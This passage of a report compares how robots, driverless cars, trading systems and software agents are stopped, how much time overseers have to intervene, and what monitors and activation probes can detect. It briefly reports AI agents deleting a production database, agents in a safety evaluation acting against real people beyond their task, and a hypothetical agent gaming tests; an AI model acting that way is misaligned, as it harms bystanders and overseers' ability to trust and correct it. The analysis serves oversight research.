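- **Category 0:** cut the power to the motors at once.
- **Category 1:** bring the machine to a controlled stop under power, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

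An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so that the machine ends up without power. Category 2 suits a pause, such as when a person briefly enters a robot's work area.

A typical industrial arm can tolerate a category 0 stop because it is bolted to the floor and has brakes that clamp its joints when the power fails. It may drop what it is carrying or swing slightly before the brakes hold. A two-legged humanoid robot stands by constantly adjusting its joints, as a person does, so it falls if it loses power. Anyone close enough to make an emergency stop necessary may also be close enough to be hit when the robot falls.

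A humanoid therefore needs something like a category 1 stop, in which it gets into a stable position before the power goes off. Agility Robotics designed its Digit 5 humanoid to avoid people, stand still or sit down when its sensors detect someone nearby (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Sitting down takes time, power and a working balance controller. If the balance controller has failed, the robot needs a separate fallback controller or a way to make its fall less dangerous. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found growing interest in control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls, but also that safety standards lag behind the technology.

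### What a driverless car has to do to stop

A driverless car can stop without falling over, but it may block traffic. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. If no human driver is ready to take over, the driving system has to bring the car to this state by itself.

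The definition allows the car to stop in its lane or leave the flow of traffic first, and the better choice depends on the situation. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on highways, a car making this kind of emergency stop must turn on its hazard lights and should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². From 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), a car braking at that limit stops in about 16.7² ÷ (2 × 4) = 35 meters.

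A self-driving car that stops in a lane is in danger of being hit if other cars are approaching quickly. Many cars stopping at once can also block city streets, as Waymo's did during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025. Pulling over avoids these problems, but the car has to drive further after something has gone wrong.

A maneuver meant to make a situation safer can injure someone, as happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver struck a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, and stopped with her underneath it. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, then began pulling the car toward the side of the road, as it was designed to do for safety after such a crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles per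 hour, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

The car had already stopped, and staying there would have been safer. The rule "pull over after a collision" was reasonable for most crashes, but it depended on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit and where that person or object now was. In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would remain stationary after crashes like this one.

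Cruise was also slow to disclose what had happened. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then halted driverless service across the United States, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road-safety regulator for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

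### A software agent halted halfway

Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also be unsafe, even though an overseer can simply end the program. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes an agent that attempted migrations, which change how a database stores its data, on a live database. Suppose an agent is running a migration to store customers' first and last names separately. It has to add two new columns, copy every customer's name into them, and delete the old column. If someone stops it during the copying, some customers will have their names in the new columns and others won't. A program that expects only the old format or only the new one will fail for some of them.

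The harm from stopping a database migration partway depends on how the migration was prepared. If the whole migration is one transaction, the database discards the unfinished work when the agent's connection drops, so a sudden stop is harmless. Some databases, such as PostgreSQL, allow this for most structural changes. Others, such as MySQL, make each structural change permanent as soon as it finishes, so a stop between steps leaves the database partly converted.

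The stop categories have rough counterparts here, although no standard defines them for agents:

| | Robot arm | Agent running a migration |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Cut the power; brakes clamp the joints | End the program; the database discards any open transaction |
| Category 1 | Slow down under control, then cut the power | Finish or reverse the current step, then remove the agent's access |
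| Category 2 | Hold still with the power on | Pause with the transaction open, which may make other users wait |

Chen and colleagues designed Cordon to respond to a crash according to the stage the task had reached. If the agent has prepared a task but no command has run, Cordon can cancel it automatically. If commands have started and the records are incomplete, Cordon leaves the decision to a person, because it can't prove how far the commands got. There was similar uncertainty about the Cruise car's situation, but its software went ahead with a maneuver.

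Stopping a software agent partway through a database conversion won't make anything fall on someone, as stopping a physical agent can, and an engineer can usually inspect the database before choosing what to do. That advantage shrinks if the database is in use, because customers keep placing orders while the engineer thinks, and every new order makes it harder to restore a saved copy without losing someone's work.

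### Is physical harm irreversible and digital harm reversible?

The claim that physical harm is permanent and software harm can be undone has clear exceptions on both sides. Most of the failures in experiments on robot arms, such as a cube left on the table, only waste time. And if a software agent leaks a secret, nobody can retrieve it once strangers have copied it. Defenders of the claim could reply that these cases are unusual, so it matters how common they are.

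The best available count of irreversible software tools comes from Waghmare and Sufi, who labeled 536 tools that agents can use. Of these, 333 only read information. They labeled 115 of the other 203, or 57%, as irreversible. This suggests that irreversible actions are not rare in software, but it is weak evidence about actual harm, because they counted tools rather than how often agents use them and labeled each tool by its broadest effect. The labels are also drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 ratings stayed the same, though 67 of the 73 that changed were changed to less reversible.

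The claim is more convincing as one about what designers can do in advance. Digital state is easy to copy, so a developer can often make an action reversible before an agent takes it. Railway did this by adding a 48-hour delay. Zhai and colleagues similarly conclude that better tools can make an action easier to undo, but a better planner cannot. Robot designers have fewer such options. They can limit a robot's speed and force, which makes injuries rarer and milder. But because a person's body can't be copied and restored, they can't make an injury reversible, though surgeons may be able to repair it. In 2019, for example, a robotic arm ruptured the intestines of a worker who had gone inside the machine to troubleshoot a laser, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

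Copying doesn't help, however, when the harm consists of what other people have learned or received. Harm therefore seems to be reversible mainly when its effects stay within something that the agent's operator controls and can restore or replace. Software actions probably meet this condition more often than physical ones, though leaks and payments don't, and a robot that handles cheap objects in an empty room does. The worst physical harms are also much more serious, because they include deaths.

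To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how often people recover from harmful actions in each field, and at what cost. Suppose that people fully restore a share *r* of harmful actions, compensate for a share *k*, and can do neither for a share *x*. If C is the average cost in each class, including lost time, the average loss per harmful action is:

L = r·Cᵣ + k·Cₖ + x·Cₓ

A field can recover from a larger share of its mistakes than another and still lose more per mistake on average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restored mistake costs $100 and a compensated one $1,000 in both fields. Software engineers restore 90% of mistakes and compensate for 8%, and the remaining 2% cost $1 million each. Their average loss is $90 + $80 + $20,000 = $20,170. Robot operators restore only 60% and compensate for 39.9%, and the remaining 0.1% are injuries valued at $10 million each. Their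 average loss is $60 + $399 + $10,000 = $10,459, about half that of software, despite the lower recovery rate. People who object to putting a price on injuries could compare the classes separately, but they would still need to know what share of mistakes falls into each class.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often the harm done by software agents and robots can be undone. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, catalogs 188 cases in which software agents caused damage without an attacker. It can't provide a recovery rate, because people rarely report a deletion that they undid within a minute. Workplace injury records also miss minor harm, such as broken plates. A fair comparison would need every harmful action from a known number of tasks, along with the time and money spent on recovery and whatever remained lost. Hosting companies could supply part of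 this by publishing how often customers cancel a deletion during the delay before it becomes permanent, and how often they ask for help afterward. Robot operators would have to combine their records of resets with repair bills and injury claims.

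## How much time there is to intervene

When nobody can undo a harmful action, an overseer has to catch it in time. Five delays use up the latency budget:

t_sense + t_monitor + t_comm + t_decide + t_act ≤ D

Here t_sense is the time until a sign of trouble reaches the monitor, t_monitor is the monitor's computing time, and t_comm is the time messages spend in transit. t_decide is the time a person or a rule then takes to choose a response, and t_act is the time the response takes to work. D is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the harm. A monitor that checks only at intervals can add up to one full interval to t_sense.

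| Delay | Robot behind a laser scanner | Car that asks for remote advice | Coding agent with a command classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The scanner sweeps the floor | Cameras record the scene | The program receives the tool call |
| Monitor computation | A safety circuit checks for anyone inside the zone | The driving system finds that it is unsure | The classifier reads the call |
| Communication | A signal travels along a wire | Images and advice cross a mobile network | A request travels to a server |
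| Decision | None, because the stop is automatic | A person studies the images and answers | The program applies the verdict |
| Intervention | The robot brakes | The car follows or rejects the advice | The program doesn't run the command |

Engineers can shorten the delays on the left of the inequality, but they have less control over D. For a robot, D depends on how fast it and nearby people or objects are moving, and how far apart they are. In most software environments, a tool call has no effect until the surrounding program carries it out, so a blocking monitor could take a second or an hour without missing its deadline.

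### Surroundings that keep moving

*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how computation delays affect VLAs handling moving objects in simulation. With objects moving at 0.1 m/s, a delay of 100 milliseconds, in which an object moves only one centimeter, reduced success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another.

Pausing the robot while the model computes doesn't solve the problem, because the object keeps moving. Suppose the robot carries out H actions, then holds still for L time steps while the model prepares the next batch. Wen and colleagues calculate the average age of the image behind each action as:

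(H − 1)/2 + L

With five actions per batch, 50 ms per step and a 100 ms delay (L = 2 steps), the robot acts on images that are on average four steps (200 ms) old. If the model instead computes continuously while the robot moves, the average age falls to (3L − 1)/2 = 2.5 steps (125 ms). But the robot needs a new batch every 100 ms instead of every 350 ms, which takes more computing power.

A blocking monitor on such a robot would increase L, so it could cause failures even when it approved every action. Wen and colleagues point out that in older benchmarks, where the objects stand still, a slow model just takes longer to finish. Delay usually has the same effect on a coding agent that edits files in its own folder.

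### Turning time into distance

Machine builders have long converted the latency budget into a distance. The international standard ISO 13855 sets out how far a safeguard, such as a light curtain or laser scanner, must be from a dangerous machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition, defines this separation distance as the minimum needed to prevent a person from reaching the hazard before the dangerous movement stops. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

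S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the person's approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. T is the total time from detection until the machine is safe, including the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts. Z covers other uncertainties, such as measurement error. The 2010 edition had the simpler form S = (K × T) + C, with a single allowance C.

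A worked example appears in DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers. A sensor above an industrial robot watches the space around it, and the system takes 0.3 seconds to stop the robot. The sensor can't reliably detect anything smaller than 70 mm, so it might miss an outstretched arm, which adds 850 mm. Another 50 mm allows for error in locating the person and 70 mm for the sensor's resolution:

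S = (1,600 × 0.3) + 850 + 50 + 70 = 1,450 mm

A sensor that can detect 55 mm objects would pick up a forearm, which would reduce the distance to 973 mm. In this example, better sensing saves almost as much space as an instant stop, which would save only the 480 mm added by the stopping time.

The formula also gives the maximum stopping time for a given distance. If the factory has room for only 1,200 mm, the system with the coarser sensor must stop the robot within (1,200 − 970) ÷ 1,600 = 0.14 seconds. Below 970 mm, no stopping time is short enough, and the designers need a better sensor or a fence.

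The standard behind these calculations covers only people aged 14 and over, and it excludes anyone who runs, jumps or falls toward the machine. A mobile robot can also bring the hazard closer while it brakes, so the 2024 edition adds a term for the machine's own movement. Even with these limits, an engineer can calculate a deadline in advance from a few measured quantities, whereas there is no equivalent formula for how soon a software agent's next command might do harm.

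### A car and its remote advisers

A car traveling at 13 m/s (47 km/h) covers 3.25 meters during a one-way message delay of 250 ms. If a remote person had to spot a hazard and order the car to brake, the images and the order would each be delayed that long, and the car would cover 6.5 meters. The person's reaction time of one second would add 13 meters, and braking at 6 m/s² would add another 13² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 14 meters, for a total of about 34 meters. A computer in the car that reacted in 0.2 seconds could stop it within 17 meters.

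*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers the delays at seven companies. The last column of the table shows how far a car moving at 13 m/s travels during the longest delay given for each company.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Distance at the longest delay given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to US staff, 250 ms to staff abroad | Not stated | 3.3 m |
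| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 6.5 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | Not stated | 3.9 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated | 2.6 m |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms | 4.3 m |
| Aurora | No answer | No answer | Unknown |
| Tesla | No answer | No answer | Unknown |

Readers can't rank the companies from these figures, because some gave averages, Waymo gave medians, and most gave no worst case. All seven also declined to say how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't estimate how often a delay might matter.

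No federal rule sets a maximum delay for remote *assistance* of autonomous vehicles, and Senator Markey's office found no research that sets one. The office does cite research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote *driving* dangerous. Markey asked the federal road-safety agency to investigate and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. In July 2026 the Trump administration was still developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

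The companies reply that their staff don't need to react quickly. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its staff give advice and do not drive. It adds in its letter to the senator that the driving system handles all collision avoidance and resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person answers.

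The letter also says that a complete answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time a person needs to review the request. The difference between 150 and 250 ms is therefore a small part of the total. At 13 m/s, a car covers 39 meters in three seconds, so no one could rely on remote assistance to prevent a collision. Waymo's reply is convincing on that point but less reassuring about outdated or wrong advice, because safety then depends on the car rejecting it. A Waymo car did pass a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

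Slowing down is another way to gain time. Motional's letter says its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they receive help. A car that has stopped somewhere safe can wait for an answer much as a coding agent waits for approval. Tesla lets staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less and can't exceed 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.1 meters during a 250 ms delay.

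### How long the computing takes

The fastest monitors for robot arms are probes, small programs that read the internal activations a VLA produces as it chooses its next movements. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that adds less than 1 ms per step. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports times between 0.12 and 7.3 ms for seven earlier monitors on a single workstation graphics processor. It also reports that its own probe runs 5 to 20,000 times faster than monitors that consult a separate large model.

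*Foresight* (2026) describes a slower monitor, which takes about 183 ms per check on a data-center GPU. Nearly all of that time goes into running its world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change given the robot's actions. The final verdict takes as little as 0.08 ms.

The interval between checks can delay detection more than the computing time does. *Foresight* runs once per batch of movements, which is every 16 steps for one of the VLAs it monitors. At 20 steps per second, a problem that began just after a check could go unnoticed for 0.8 seconds until the next check, which takes another 0.18 seconds.

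A probe is likewise limited by the speed of the VLA it reads. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 VLAs on computers small enough to fit on a robot. On one of these, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a single call took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds, depending on the model, before optional speed-ups. A probe on the slowest model would get new activations only every few seconds.

Xu and colleagues tested 19 configurations on the Jetson, and 10 produced actions as fast as the simulator carried them out, which was one every 50 ms. But a model that keeps up can still react slowly. If it produces 50 actions per call, it has 2.5 seconds to prepare the next batch, and if the robot carries out the whole batch, it moves for 2.5 seconds without using a new image.

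Published speeds can also leave out some delays. *TurboVLA* (2026) runs at 32 Hz on a desktop GPU, or about 31 ms per call. The timing starts when the images are already in the GPU's memory and excludes input preparation, communication and the robot's movement, so an overseer has to add the time these take.

Evaluations of monitors have a similar gap. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes at or before the moment human labelers marked as the start of the failure. This is more useful than asking only whether a monitor raised an alarm during the run. But an alarm that comes just as the failure starts still counts as early, and it leaves no time to brake or correct the movement. A stricter test would set the deadline earlier by the time the intervention needs.

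### Fast checks and slow checks

A monitor that considers more evidence usually needs more time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision the diagnosis was meant to prevent. Designers therefore combine fast, simple checks with slower, more capable ones.

Nowaczyk explains the trade-off in terms of older agent designs. A reactive system maps sensor input directly to actions, so it responds quickly but can't look ahead. A deliberative system plans with a model of the world, but the plan may be out of date by the time it is ready. Nowaczyk considers a hybrid design the most practical, with reactive layers for tight control and deliberative layers for goals and replanning.

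The separation-distance formula shows why the fast check shouldn't wait for the slow one. If the robot in the German example could stop only after a monitor as slow as *Foresight* had confirmed the danger, T would rise by 0.183 seconds and the safeguard would have to be 293 mm further away. If the two checks run in parallel and either can stop the robot, the slower one adds nothing to the distance.

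A slow monitor can also help by acting before an emergency. If it detects a crowded street and halves the car's speed from 13 to 6.5 m/s, the braking distance at 6 m/s² falls from 14 to 3.5 meters. The fast check then has more time if someone steps out.

Nowaczyk warns that hybrids usually fail through poor coordination, such as unclear authority between layers. The Cruise crash in San Francisco could be seen as an example. The car had stopped, but its software was then allowed to start pulling over based on a wrong account of the crash. One remedy would be to require stronger evidence for restarting a car than for stopping it.

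Software monitors can be layered too, as with Anthropic's two-stage command classifier, but usually to save time and computing costs on harmless calls. With a robot, the fast layer may be the only one that can respond before someone gets hurt.

### Does software have time to spare?

The deletion of PocketOS's database only partly supports the claim that there is plenty of time to intervene with software agents. A monitor could have held the request for an hour with almost no harm, but once the agent had sent it, the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in. Software agents may therefore allow more time than robots to intervene before an action but less during it, since a robot's movement often lasts long enough for a monitor to interrupt.

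The claim also depends on the rest of the world staying still while a monitor thinks, but financial markets keep moving. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty software update. Its order router was ordinary software, but it sent orders without a human approving each one, as an AI agent might.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code on that server kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of its own and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

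Knight's systems detected a sign of the problem before the market opened and sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned an error. But Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Staff therefore spent most of the time available to intervene deciding what to do. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse by activating the old code there as well.

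Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so it could not have relied on a person to review the trades afterward. An automatic check that compared each order with a cap on the firm's total exposure could have limited the damage. Such a check is fast because, like the laser scanner around a robot, it only compares a number with a limit. The SEC already required brokers to have controls of this kind, and it fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for violating the rule.

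Exchanges can also stop the market itself. Under US rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally halts stock trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These circuit breakers halted the market four times in March 2020. They would not have stopped Knight, because its trades moved individual stocks rather than the whole index.

Even a short trading halt can help. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Prices stabilized when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Such a pause gives people and programs time to reevaluate, and it works because everyone trades through an exchange that can stop them all at once. By contrast, a robot's operator can stop the robot but not the things moving around it, such as a pedestrian or a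 falling box.

### Attackers set their own pace

In computer security, an attack can keep spreading while a defensive agent waits for approval to respond. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of computers infected by this self-spreading program initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. If a defensive agent had needed one minute to get approval to cut off a network, the number of infections could have multiplied by 2^(60/8.5), or about 130, in the meantime.

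Most intrusions are slower, but some leave little time for a person to respond. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to another on the same network. In 2024 the average was 48 minutes and the fastest case took 51 seconds. An analyst might respond in time to the average case, but would have little chance of investigating the fastest one before the attacker moved on.

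AI agents can also carry out the attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent for espionage. The agent at times made several requests per second. Anthropic could have blocked any single request in advance if a monitor had recognized it as part of an attack, but investigating the whole campaign took ten days, during which the company banned accounts as it identified them.

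These examples weaken the general claim that software has time to spare. The claim seems to hold when the agent's operator controls everything that might change during the wait, but it fails when other traders or attackers can act in the meantime. A defensive agent may then face a deadline as short as a robot's.

### What waiting costs

Even with no outside deadline, checking every action slows an agent down. If an agent makes 5,000 tool calls during a long job and waits two seconds for a monitor to check each one, the job takes an extra 10,000 seconds, or nearly 2.8 hours. If four in five calls are harmless reads that need no check, the delay falls to about 33 minutes. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each of the remaining 1,000 calls, that would add more than eight hours.

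Developers can reduce the delay from monitoring by letting reversible work continue while the monitor runs. A system like Cordon, which checks a whole task at once, replaces many short waits with one at the end.

### When review afterward is enough

An overseer can sometimes let an action go ahead and review it later. This is reasonable if someone will notice the mistake and repair it before the chance to do so runs out:

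t_notice + t_repair < W

W is the time during which a repair still works and the damage done in the meantime is acceptable. A bad edit under version control usually meets both conditions, because the old version remains available for months. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions makes W long enough for a daily review. A published password doesn't meet the conditions, because a stranger may copy and use it within seconds.

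Some robot errors can also be corrected even if they are found later. A warehouse could check each evening whether its robots had put boxes on the wrong shelves, as long as the boxes had not yet left on a truck. It couldn't wait until evening to check whether someone's hand was in a gripper's path, because the gripper could already have injured them.

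## What the overseer can see

Having time to intervene helps little if the overseer can't tell that something is wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies this problem under the name "monitorability", which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. An overseer may have evidence about the state of the world, the outcome of an action, or the agent's reasons for acting.

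Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a cupboard and a software agent has to pay an invoice. The state includes where the cup is, or how much the company owes. The outcome is whether the cup ended up in the cupboard, or whether the right supplier received the right amount. The reasons are whatever led the robot to reach for that cup, or the agent to choose that account.

### The state of the world

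Wang and colleagues argue that a coding agent can read its surroundings directly, while a robot has to reconstruct them. A robot running Thea, their control program, receives about 30 images a second, with color and depth but no labels.

Thea builds a map from these images. Each object gets an entry such as "cup_2", with a rough position, a confidence score, a stored picture and the time a camera last recorded it. The language model reads a short version of the map before each decision. If the user asks for the red cup and the map lists three cups, the model has to fetch the stored pictures to find out which is red. If the map lists no cup, the model treats the cup as not yet found and may open drawers to look for one. An overseer who reads the map therefore sees an estimate of where the cup was when a camera last recorded it, and someone may have moved it since.

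Thea also updates the map after an action, but only once a second model confirms that the action worked. If that model wrongly confirms a grasp, the map will show the robot holding a cup that is still on the table. Later steps may then rely on this error until a camera corrects it.

The argument applies best to automated monitors and remote staff. Someone standing beside the robot can see that the cup is still on the table, but someone sitting beside a computer wouldn't notice a file disappearing from a server unless a program showed it.

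Software also gives an agent or its overseer exact information only about the systems they can read. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could read the access token it had found, but Railway's servers determined what the token allowed.

### Whether an action worked

A robot's movements produce no exit code, and a VLA may not even signal that it has finished. Thea's second model, the evaluator, therefore compares the camera images with a description of how the scene should look after the action. It reports whether the action is in progress, has succeeded or has failed, and gives a reason for any failure, such as the robot stopping too far from the bottle.

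Wang and colleagues calculate how much an accurate evaluator is worth. Suppose a task has n steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. With one attempt per step, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. Now let the robot make up to k attempts at each step, and let α be the probability that the evaluator judges an attempt correctly. The robot tries again whenever the evaluator reports a failure, rightly or wrongly. The probability of this is:

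r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

A step ends well if the robot succeeds and the evaluator recognizes the success, perhaps after some retries. Adding up the chances for attempts 1 to k, and combining n equally difficult steps, gives:

P = [pα × (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r)]ⁿ

A robot doing a ten-step task might succeed on 85% of its attempts at each step (p = 0.85), with up to five attempts per step and an evaluator that is right 90% of the time. On each attempt, the chance that the robot succeeds and the evaluator accepts the result is 0.765. The robot tries again if it succeeds but the evaluator rejects the result (0.085), or if it fails and the evaluator rejects the result (0.135), so the chance of a retry is r = 0.22. In the remaining 0.015 of cases, the robot fails but the evaluator accepts the result. The chance of completing one step is therefore 0.765 × (1 − 0.22⁵) ÷ 0.78 = 0.980, and the chance of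 completing all ten is about 0.82.

| Evaluator | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None, with one attempt per step | 0.850 | 0.20 |
| Coin toss (α = 0.5) | 0.823 | 0.14 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.980 | 0.82 |
| Right 93% of the time, close to Thea's measured accuracy | 0.987 | 0.87 |
| Perfect | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

At 90% accuracy, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from failures that the evaluator accepts. They make up 0.015 ÷ 0.78, or 1.9%, of the results it accepts, and extra attempts can't remove them. Even with unlimited retries, the robot would complete the ten steps only about 82% of the time.

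The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues consider this conservative, because a robot that knows why it failed can change its position or grip before trying again. But some failures repeat. Suppose the robot can never grasp the object in 5% of steps, but does well enough on the others to keep its average success rate at 0.85. Even with a perfect evaluator, it would then complete ten steps at most 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the time, instead of 99.9%. The evaluator's mistakes may also repeat, for example if the camera never has a clear view of the gripper. The robot also can't try again if its first attempt broke the cup.

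Wang and colleagues tested the evaluator on 90 moments from runs on three robots. Thirty came after a success, 30 during an action and 30 after a failure from which the robot had not recovered. Two people labeled each moment using the full recording. The evaluator got 84 right, or 93.3%. In all six errors it reported a success that had not happened, four times during an action and twice after a failure. These errors are the more serious kind, because the robot either stops too early or doesn't try again.

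With two misses in 30 failures, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. If it were 22%, the robot in the example would complete its ten steps only about 68% of the time, even if the evaluator never rejected a success.

### What a clean result can hide

Wang and colleagues treat α as close to 1 in software, but they acknowledge that a coding agent's work becomes hard to judge at the level of the whole task, while even a single action by a robot is hard to judge.

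Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a function that calculates sales tax, and the project's tests check it on three prices. The agent could write code that returns the right answer for those three prices and the wrong one for every other price. Every command would run without error and every test would pass. If the tests gave the right result for only 90% of changes, and their errors were independent, the chance that they were right about all ten changes in a series would be about 35%, by the same calculation as for the robot's ten steps.

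A result can also match the request and still do harm. In the database experiment described earlier, deleting the agent's table restored the original state but destroyed someone else's row.

Logs are least informative about people outside the task. They can record the request an agent sent and the reply it received, but not how the request affected anyone else. A log of the PocketOS deletion would not have shown that customers had lost their bookings.

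AISI has seen such effects in its own tests. In August 2026, it reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had taken sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the agents had internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, then restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing.

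Physical harm to bystanders is often easier to notice than harm from software agents, because it happens near the robot, where a camera or a witness may record it. But a robot can record harm without recognizing it, as the Cruise car did when it misclassified its crash.

### What a robot's activations reveal

An overseer who knows why an agent is acting may be able to predict harm before the agent's actions reveal it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that outputs only movements produces no text explaining them, so researchers train probes to detect patterns in its activations that precede a failure.

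VLA-TuG, the probe built by Podolinsky and colleagues, combines activations from the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction. A small network with a memory of earlier steps turns them into a failure score. The team trained the probe only on the part of each failed run before the failure, reasoning that later activations would teach it what a failure looks like instead of what leads to one.

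The score is the share of failures that the probe flags before or as they begin, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect probe would score 100%, and one whose alarms were unrelated to failure would score about 20%.

| Setting | Tasks used in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, some tasks held out | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| Simulation, a whole skill held out | 67.8 | 39.0 |
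| Real robot, one task held out | 47.6 | 25.8 |

The score of 25.8 is the best any method achieved on unseen tasks with the real robot, but it is not much better than chance. Podolinsky and colleagues can also set the alarm threshold to guarantee a limit on false alarms. On familiar tasks, the guarantee held whenever their method produced one. On unseen tasks, it held in 40% to 86% of cases, depending on the limit they chose.

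VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, from ten categories such as a bad grasp or a bad placement. The type comes closer to explaining a failure than a single score does. On familiar tasks with the real robot, its predictions were 171% more accurate than always guessing the most common type, but on unseen tasks they were only 8% more accurate.

Bhardwaj and colleagues designed a simpler monitor, called Progress Probes. They need only successful runs to fit a linear formula that estimates, from the activations, what fraction of the task remains. The monitor compares this estimate with a schedule. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half of the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe's estimate at that point is 0.8, the robot is behind by 0.3. A large enough lag sets off an alarm.

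Progress Probes reports its results as AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. In simulation, the probe scored 0.91 on whole runs when its training covered all the tasks and 0.90 on unseen tasks. On a real arm, where it scored individual moments in 120 runs, the corresponding figures were 0.78 and 0.81. The probe therefore seems to carry over to new tasks better than VLA-TuG, although the two measures aren't directly comparable, because VLA-TuG gets no credit for an alarm after the failure has begun.

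Many of the alarms from Progress Probes came late. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor had caught 19% of the failures in simulation by halfway through the run and 64% by the end. Some of the late detections may have little to do with the activations, because the lag also grows when a run lasts longer than usual. The probe did worst on the task of pouring coffee beans, with an AUROC of 0.26 when its training included that task. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans may barely change the activations.

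How well a probe detects failures also depends on the VLA. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trained probes on three simulated tasks and tested them on seven others. Its best probe distinguished failing moments from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91 for the VLA π0 but only 0.67 for OpenVLA.

Activations seem to add something to what an overseer can observe from outside, but perhaps not much. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) predicted failures in 1,400 simulated runs of OpenVLA under altered conditions, such as different lighting or a moved camera. After 60 actions, their predictor's AUROC was 0.85 with activations gathered during the run and 0.79 without them.

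Results are mixed on whether probes or outside monitors work better. *ReAP*, which works from camera images and proposed actions, beat the better of two older activation probes on a measure that combines accuracy and promptness, by 0.70 to 0.62 on OpenVLA and 0.78 to 0.76 on π0. But Park, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that their activation probe was 13.1% more accurate than a monitor based on a separate vision-language model. The result probably depends on which probe and outside monitor researchers compare.

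A high score on any of these probes means that the activations resemble those that preceded earlier failures, but it does not provide a reason in the ordinary sense. A robot that skillfully carried out a harmful instruction might not raise the score, because it would be succeeding at its task.

### What a language model writes down

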